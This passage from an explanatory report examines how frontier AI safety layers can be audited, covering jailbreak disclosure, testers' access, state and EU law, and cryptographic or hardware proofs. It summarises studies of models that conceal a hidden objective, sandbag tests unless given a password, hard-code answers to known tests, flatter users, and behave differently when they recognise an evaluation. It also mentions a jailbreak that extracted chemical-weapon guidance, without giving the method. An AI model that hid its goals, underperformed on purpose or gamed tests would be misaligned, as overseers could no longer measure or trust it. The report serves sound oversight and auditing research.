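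According to the same post, a company in the United States might sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking technical protections on copyrighted works. The post adds that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, OpenAI characterised the newspaper's research into its model as hacking. A court might reject that argument, but a university researcher may not be able to afford the legal defence.

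Someone who finds a serious jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. In an August 2026 article, Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher who has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave report that among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report one. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that Grok had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe an attack method. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

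Disclosure rules can differ even within one company. Anthropic lets anyone report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5, and tell other affected companies about it, without signing a confidentiality agreement. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks pays up to $35,000 but accepts only approved participants, who must sign a confidentiality agreement. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government forced Fable 5 offline. The timing supports their explanation, but cybersecurity also has a much older tradition of open disclosure, and a leaked biology jailbreak might do more damage.

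Testers whom a company invites avoid most of these problems but depend on the company for access and often for pay. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said it offers payment to all its outside assessors, and Google DeepMind said it also pays testers. Both said the payments do not depend on the findings. OpenAI named only three assessors as having no financial ties to it: the UK and US government institutes and the nonprofit METR. At both companies, the longest continuous access for any outside tester before release was between two and three weeks, with limits on the number of queries. Even an unconditional fee can influence a tester who hopes for another contract, and a tester who publishes embarrassing results has no guarantee of access to the next model.

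Confidentiality agreements also limit what testers can tell the public. Outsiders who test an OpenAI model before release need approval to publish their results, and OpenAI decides what goes into its system card. They can publish without approval only if they repeat the tests on the released model. The reward programmes are stricter: Anthropic forbids participants to disclose even fixed jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. Gleave and Barton-Cooper note that participants may not be free to warn a second company whose model has the same flaw.

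The remaining barrier is that the system may change after the review. The UK's AI Security Institute tested pre-release versions of Opus 4.7, and OpenAI gave its testers early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the final candidates. Even if the final candidate has the same weights as the released model, the provider can edit the system prompt or adjust a filter later. Anthropic's public log lists three updates to the prompt for Sonnet 4.5 and three for Haiku 4.5, but no company publishes a similar log for its filters. A provider that retrained a filter every month would run about a dozen versions between annual audits.

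### Protecting researchers and handling their reports

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to ban or throttle those researchers' accounts. Both would cover research into any undesirable output, whereas most existing protections covered only conventional security flaws, such as those that let someone break into another person's account. The Knight First Amendment Institute post reports that OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to "model vulnerability research".

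A company's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors, so the legal safe harbour would reduce researchers' legal risk but not remove it. The technical safe harbour is harder to run because a researcher testing a bioweapons filter and an attacker trying to beat it may send identical messages. An account monitor that exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research would be useless. Under the proposal, independent reviewers would approve researchers in advance, or at least examine disputed bans afterwards. Advance approval would still exclude some people, but the company being tested would no longer decide which ones.

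Two years later, Gleave and Barton-Cooper still found that safe harbours might not clearly cover jailbreaks. They want companies to accept reports all year, publish the criteria for rating severity, and allow appeals to an independent expert. Confidentiality agreements would still cover the harmful answers and the full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed, and could inform governments and other affected companies.

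In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and give the companies a limited time to fix it. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center in the US has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process, but AI companies don't have to respond.

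The clearinghouse would produce statistics that no company now publishes about itself. It would also hold working jailbreaks that criminals would want to steal, a risk that the plan's vetting and secure handling only partly address. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, might gain work from such a system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports because a record of known flaws could help someone sue them. If so, a voluntary clearinghouse would have trouble recruiting the companies that most need it.

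### The case for secrecy

Companies have some good reasons to withhold information, and these vary by layer. An attacker with a copy of a filter could test prompts against it in private without risking a ban. On the public service, if each attempt carried a 5% chance of a ban, the attacker would lose an account after 20 attempts on average. Exact thresholds and blocklists would help attackers in a similar way, but less.

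Overall error rates and broad policies would help attackers much less. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they withhold other information, had disclosed enough about how they prevent theft of their models to earn the point for that item. The researchers argue that disclosing this much detail reduces security little or not at all. The same argument should apply to a filter's error rate on a private test set, from which an attacker could estimate roughly how many attempts will fail but not which ones.

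Trade secrets matter most for training data, preference ratings and the weights on reward signals, all of which a competitor could use. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to keep quiet about training data. IBM nevertheless disclosed all 34 of the index's items on data, computing power and methods, so a commercial company can disclose this information. But IBM sells to businesses that ask for it, and it put the total cost of the model the index scored at about $10 million. A company that spends far more on a model has more to lose if rivals learn how it was made.

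Monitoring logs and users' ratings can contain private conversations, which is a strong reason not to publish them. Giving auditors a closed model's weights would create more copies to protect from theft, and a thief could remove its safeguards as easily as those of an open-weight model.

Most of these objections are to publication, and an auditor can examine a system without publishing its details. OpenAI has already given the UK's AI Security Institute this kind of confidential access. An auditor can also work on the provider's computers, so the weights don't have to leave them. The public then has to trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing most of the evidence, so it matters who picks the auditor and who pays them.

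### What the laws require

Three US states have passed similar laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template of definitions, thresholds and duties. DLA Piper (2026) also finds the three laws very similar, apart from the audit provisions in the Illinois law.

| Law | Start date | Who can check | What they can examine |
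|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | State officials receive reports | Paperwork |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | State officials receive reports | Paperwork |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | An auditor hired by the developer | Unredacted paperwork and any other material the audit reasonably needs |
| EU AI Act | Fines and inspections since August 2026 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The model itself, including source code, on request |

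#### California

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and summarize for the state the risks of using such models inside the company. According to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify what they removed. LexBlog reports that they must keep the unredacted versions for at least five years.

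The law gives no outsider the right to inspect a filter or a model. It works mainly by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework. Suppose a company's framework promises to screen biology requests and an engineer switches the filter off. If the company still says it is following the framework, that statement may be illegal, but someone has to discover the change first. That person is most likely to be an employee, and the law protects whistleblowers. The legislature recognised these limits in its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), where it wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

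#### New York

The amended RAISE Act closely resembles California's law but requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Officials would learn of a serious failure sooner, but still through the developer's own report.

All three states also require large developers to state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

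#### Illinois

SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from self-reporting to verification. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the terms, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the outcome. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

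The developer must give this auditor the materials that are "reasonably necessary", and that phrase determines how closely the auditor can examine the safety layers. If a framework promises a certain filter, the auditor can make a good case for seeing its test results, thresholds and change logs. It is less clear whether "materials" includes live access to the model or its weights. The logs might also be false, but Illinois creates confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections that could help an employee expose an altered log (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

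The larger limitation is that the auditor only has to judge whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework duties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what a framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from the company's own use of its models. Flattery and political bias are not on that list, so these audits would probably not have covered the GPT-4o update or the edits to Grok's prompt. A vague framework is also easy to follow because it gives the auditor few specific limits to check. Experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds.

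The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $3 million penalty is 0.03% of revenue.

#### The European Union

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including its source code.

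Of the four laws, this one offers the clearest way to examine the safety layers themselves, but the Commission decides when to use it. The Commission can evaluate a model to determine whether the provider complies, if documents are not enough to do so, or to investigate systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The law gives no right of access to a university or newspaper that suspects an unannounced change to a chatbot.

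A voluntary code of practice gives providers a way to show that they comply with the Act. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. The evaluators should get enough access to test the model properly, for example to its internal activity, its system prompt, and a version with the fewest safeguards. They could then compare the model's own refusals with those of the finished product. Providers also need the evaluators' permission to store or analyse what the evaluators type, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the questions in an audit.

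Providers can skip outside evaluation if they show that a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Meta must still comply with the Act but can demonstrate compliance another way.

China's security assessments mainly check whether a model enforces the state's limits on content, so approval could require a political restriction that an independent auditor might report as a problem.

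### Government testing and levels of assurance

Some of the deepest access so far has come through voluntary agreements with government institutes. OpenAI showed the UK's AI Security Institute how its safeguards work and gave outside testers versions of its models that refuse less. Anthropic let the UK institute read the full reasoning of an unreleased Opus 4.7 while the institute tested it for signs of misalignment. These institutes have expertise and security clearances that few universities can match, and OpenAI lists both the UK and US institutes as financially independent of it.

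The public sees only part of what government testers find. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private, and Anthropic published its own summary of the findings about its systems. Governments may also have interests of their own. The US government was testing Anthropic's safeguards in the same months it was fighting the company in court over military use of Claude. The testing agreements are also voluntary, so a company can offer less access to its next model.

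Readers can't tell from the word "audit" whether someone spent two weeks with an API or a year with the company's logs. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants auditors to state which it was. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

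The levels would make audits easier to compare, and a customer or regulator could demand a particular one. Each level describes how much confidence an audit justifies, so a company with poor safeguards could undergo a very rigorous audit and fail it. An Illinois audit would be closer to the lower end, since it happens once a year and depends largely on material the developer supplies. None of the four laws requires anything like AAL-4, which would also need technical methods for detecting a deceptive provider.

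## Experiments with auditing methods and levels of access

An Illinois auditor will mostly see documents, while experts working for the European Commission can ask for access to the model itself. Researchers have tested how much such differences matter by planting problems in models and measuring how often auditors with different tools find them. Others have built prototypes that let a provider prove claims about its system without revealing the weights or prompts.

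### The case for deeper access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor with only black-box access will miss too much. The inputs an auditor thinks to try usually don't trigger backdoors or rare failures. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

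An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would shift the answer, and use this to build an attack. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing this on an open model and then trying the result on these closed models. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether dangerous abilities come back.

White-box access might even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander. But if no classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, the model would have little basis for treating the two groups differently.

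Outside-the-box access mostly helps auditors decide what to test. For instance, if a narrow group of people rated the training answers, auditors can test for that group's biases. If auditors can see the company's own test results, they can concentrate on whatever the company neglected.

Casper and colleagues support their argument with a survey of techniques rather than a comparison of auditors at work. They concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. Three of them worked for Apollo Research, which carries out model evaluations. Google took the opposite view in 2021, telling the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Experiments since then provide some support for each side.

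Deeper access also carries a risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access", in which auditors run their own analyses on the model through a special interface but cannot copy the weights. The interface needs careful design because auditors could reconstruct the weights from some internal quantities. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules borrowed from financial auditing. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site work but consider it unfeasible for now, so they focus on protecting remote access from theft and tampering.

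### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of what auditors can find. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about flaws in the reward models used for RLHF, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned to aim for high reward-model scores by exploiting the flaws described in the documents, including flaws it had not been trained to exploit. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

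Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, used prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

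The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it rests on only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The three successful teams all had both the weights and the data, so it is unclear which mattered more. The data may also have been unusually helpful, because it contained documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit. A fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI traced to the balance between reward signals, might leave no such documents in the data.

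### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced them in *AuditBench* with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it many more models to examine. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, among them flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to disclose it produced 56 models.

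The investigator could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. The table gives some of the overall success rates.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
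|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without access to the model's weights. The first, text completion, has the model continue a plain text outside the usual chat format. The second has it write what a user might say next. The third, prefilling, makes it begin its answer with words the auditor has chosen. A helper model wrote many varied prompts for each technique and collected the results.

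The second technique revealed that one model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When asked to write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how it treated people from different companies. With this tool and the helper, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped.

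White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Sparse autoencoders raised the detection of one model's bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, though two of the helper-assisted techniques detected it in 15. On models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. For the hardest group, which had also learned the behaviour from example conversations, no tool of any kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

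Extra tools can make an audit worse by distracting the investigator. Steering a model toward honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. In other runs, the investigator had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

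The results suggest that a modest extension of black-box access can help an auditor more than white-box access that the auditor doesn't know how to use. A chatbot user normally can't prefill an answer or leave out the chat format, but a provider could let auditors do both without exposing any weights. The results don't show that weights are useless to auditors, because a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5, which was Anthropic's small model, might make better use of the same tools.

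### Models that underperform on purpose

Every model in *AuditBench* had something for auditors to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic, looked at models that hide their abilities during tests and also included models that didn't. One team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three had no hidden abilities but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

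A second team had 160 person-hours to find the two culprits among the five models by reading answers, trying different prompts and using linear probes on the models' internal activity. It identified one culprit, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three innocent models. The culprits had learned to imitate a weaker model's actual answers, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes flagged one culprit on many tests, but the innocent models' habits also triggered them.

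The team then had another 80 hours, during which it could also retrain the models. It flagged the model it had missed before but still classified only two of the five correctly, so at least two of its three errors were false positives. Flipping a coin for each model would give two or fewer correct answers half the time. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

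Retraining was far more useful for removing the underperformance than for detecting it. After training on a single correct example from the relevant test, both of the deliberately underperforming models performed at their full ability. Some of the other models improved as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. But an auditor measuring how dangerous a model is may not need to know this, because she can train the model briefly, test it again and use the higher score. A provider could allow this through an interface while keeping the weights on its own computers.

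The remedy didn't work when the model was trained on a different test from the one it was failing, so an auditor needs at least one good answer for each kind of task. The models tested had also learned a simple rule for when to hide their abilities. A model that reasoned about when to hide them might resist retraining, or it might reveal in its reasoning that it was hiding them.

### When a model recognises the test

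The researchers chose a password as the signal for the model to behave differently, but a model could also treat the test itself as that signal. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier findings that leading models can recognise when they are being evaluated and act differently as a result. This makes a test less informative even if the provider is honest and nobody intended the effect.

A hypothetical model gives harmful help in 4% of attempts when it classifies the user as real and in 0.5% when it classifies the prompt as a likely test. If it classifies 70% of the auditor's prompts as likely tests, the auditor measures 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 1.55%, well under half the true rate. Sending more prompts would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 4%. To correct the estimate, the auditor would need to know how often the model classifies prompts as likely tests, and may not be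 able to work that out from the answers alone.

Tlaie and Farrell argue that auditors with access to a model's internals can discover harmful abilities in any setting. That may be true of abilities, but an audit of refusals also has to establish how the model uses them, which can still depend on whether it detects signs of a test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite attempts to steer models that detect tests into acting as they would in ordinary use. Their own experience with steering toward honesty is a reason for caution, because an altered model may show faults that the public version doesn't have.

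Real users' conversations would make the most convincing test questions, but they are private, and the auditor's own questions have to stay secret from the provider.

### Running the test in a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment could protect both sides' secrets. This is hardware that runs code in isolation and can prove to others which code ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's cloud that works as follows:

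1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. An isolated machine starts up from published software. The hardware signs a fingerprint of that software, so both sides can check what is running before they send anything.
3. The provider sends its encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the isolated machine can decrypt them, so neither side sees the other's material.
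4. The machine runs the test and releases a single overall result. A signed statement ties the result to fingerprints of the model and the test, and goes into a public log.
5. When a user later asks the model a question, another isolated machine first checks that the weights match the audited fingerprint. The user gets a signed statement linking the answer to the audit.

The largest model in the prototype was Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to fit into memory. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. A test that needs a million tokens of answers would therefore take more than six days instead of about 80 minutes. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics processor. Most of the increase comes from using a general-purpose processor, while isolation itself roughly doubles the cost. Schnabl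 and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in isolation could reduce the overhead to about five times.

A one-off test at $58 per million tokens is affordable. Model size is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the largest models need many graphics processors working together, which the isolation technology of 2025 did not support. A provider could have the auditor test a compressed copy instead, but the copy may behave differently from the original. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9%.

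Both sides also have to trust Amazon, which makes the hardware. The signed result shows only that this model got this score on this test. If the test is poor or the model recognises it, the result will be poor even though the signature is valid. The system prompt and filters would also have to run inside the isolated machine. Otherwise, the provider could change them after the audit without changing the model's fingerprint.

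### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic proofs can show, without relying on special hardware, which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source system that does this. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it generates a proof that the committed model produces this answer from this prompt. The user's computer can check the proof quickly. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement.

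The difficulty is that proofs are slow to produce. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to process the prompt on a fast conventional system. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, compares proving times per parameter and token. The last column applies those rates to 1,000 tokens.

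| System | Largest model in the comparison | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights | Calculated time for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | 30.2 | Yes | 390 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48–0.75 | No | 15–24 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 0.56 | Yes | 10 seconds |

Llama 4 Maverick is quick to prove for its size because it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters per token. The systems ran on different hardware, and FlashProve's figure comes from texts of 1,024 tokens, whereas real conversations can be far longer. Even so, proofs have become much faster in two years. They remain too slow to accompany every chatbot answer, and Anthropic describes its work as "intermediate progress", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered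 you*.

A faster approach is to check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove an answer from Llama 2 7B, while the paper's method commits to all of the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds. The provider then gives up a little secrecy by revealing the values and weights along one path through the network. The user receives a proof of about 3.4 megabytes, which covers a small part of the computation.

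Song's system also uses spot checks but keeps the weights hidden. It addresses another weakness of FlashProve, which proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while providers run models with rounded decimals. The two versions can give different answers, so an honest provider might sometimes be unable to prove an answer it gave.

With the default settings, Song's system guarantees detection only if the provider cheats on at least half of the computation or half of the tokens. A provider that cheats on half escapes 105 random checks with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The checks depend on data the provider commits to, so the provider can secretly change that data and try again. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be about 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion. The complete scheme has three sets of 105 checks, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth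 raises the total to 2,073.

These thresholds work well for catching a provider that saves money by substituting a cheaper model, because that affects nearly all of the computation. They work less well for catching changes to a safety layer, because the first few words largely determine whether a model refuses, as Qi and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 showed. A provider that forced a refusal by replacing the first five tokens of a 1,000-token answer would have changed only 0.5% of it, and 105 random checks on that answer's tokens would miss the change more than half the time. The provider could also generate many answers and send the one it liked best, and Song's guarantee does not cover that either.

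The system would have been more useful against the edit to Grok in May 2025. Its commitment covers the hidden system prompt as well as the weights, so xAI would have had to publish a new commitment when the prompt changed. Outsiders would have known that night that something had changed, though not what. The first version does not cover filters that run as separate programs, so the provider would need to commit to those separately. Song has completed a proof with 153 checks for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Song has also run smaller or partial proofs on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

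### Proving that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for users to verify that a developer's public AI agent is checked by a well-known open-source filter, as the developer promises. A small program containing the filter's rules runs in a trusted execution environment, and everything the agent receives or sends passes through it. The hardware signs a statement containing fingerprints of the program, the user's message and the response. A user can compare these with the published code to confirm that the response went through that filter, while the developer's prompts stay private.

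The prototype made responses 25% to 38% slower, and each signed statement added about a tenth of a second. The rented computer cost 18.5 times as much as the cheapest adequate one, but still only 19 cents an hour. When the researchers altered the filter's code, the response or the signed statement, the user's check caught every change.

A filter can be proven to have run and still work poorly. On a public collection of toxic and harmless messages, the prototype's filter, Llama Guard 3 8B, caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. The filter must also be public because users have to be able to inspect the code. A malicious developer can therefore test the agent against a copy of the filter until its harmful answers get through, and those answers will still come with a valid proof that the filter ran.

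The prototype's proof is also limited because Llama Guard ran on another company's service, as did the agent's model, GPT-5.1. The signed statement shows that the program asked the filtering service for a verdict, but not that the service ran the filter it advertised. Running the filter inside the isolated machine would close this gap but require much more memory.

Each proof also covers only one response. In the demonstration, users asked for proofs in the chat, and a dishonest developer could send only those users' messages through the filter. To rule that out, every response would need a proof, and users' software would have to reject responses without one. Even then, the developer could run a second, unfiltered service under another name or for selected customers. A proof about one service contains no information about others, so an auditor would need access to billing records, server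 logs or staff to find the second one.

### Records of safety decisions

Auditors may also want to know why a model refuses, and current systems seldom record this. *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) trains a model to write a short plan before each answer, stating whether the request is an attack and whether to answer or refuse. Users don't see the plan, but the provider can log it. In training, a safe answer earns the full reward only if the plan is correct, so the model gains less from refusing everything. On a model with 3 billion parameters, the method cut successful jailbreaks from 24.0% to 11.6% and refusals of harmless requests from 11% to 2%. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters.

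An auditor with these logs could tell a model that failed to recognise an attack from one that recognised it and answered anyway. The automatic checks cover the plan's form, its label and whether it agrees with the answer, but they do not establish that the answer is safe. The provider keeps the logs, so the auditor has to trust that nobody has altered them.

The preference data behind a model's refusals is even harder to inspect. A stored label usually shows which of two answers a rater preferred, but not how the rater understood the request. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) split this judgement into steps that anyone can recheck. The language model Llama 3.3 70B identifies the topic and answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wants a specific method and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules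 turn these answers into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which response is preferred.

For example, a user might ask about a historical nerve-gas attack, and one response might explain what happened while another refuses. If the model records a sensitive topic, a historical setting and no request for a method, the explanation counts as helpful under the rules and the refusal as unjustified, so the explanation is preferred. If the model wrongly records a request for a method, the explanation counts as harmful and the refusal as justified, so the refusal is preferred. An auditor can use the record to find the one mistaken entry that reversed the preference.

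An automated solver confirmed that rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same case, but consistent rules still give wrong labels when the answers fed into them are wrong. In a check on 200 prompts that people had also labelled, the model produced usable records for 192. The other eight were all harmful prompts about self-harm, a subject on which an auditor would particularly want complete records.

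Lyu and Rahmani then trained a model on 465 pairs of responses labelled this way. The model's refusal rate fell from 45.2% to 40.8% on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and from 86.1% to 85.0% on toxic requests. The method therefore produces usable training data, at least on a small scale. But a provider could keep perfect records of its labels and still train on different ones, or give the recorded labels little weight relative to other reward signals.
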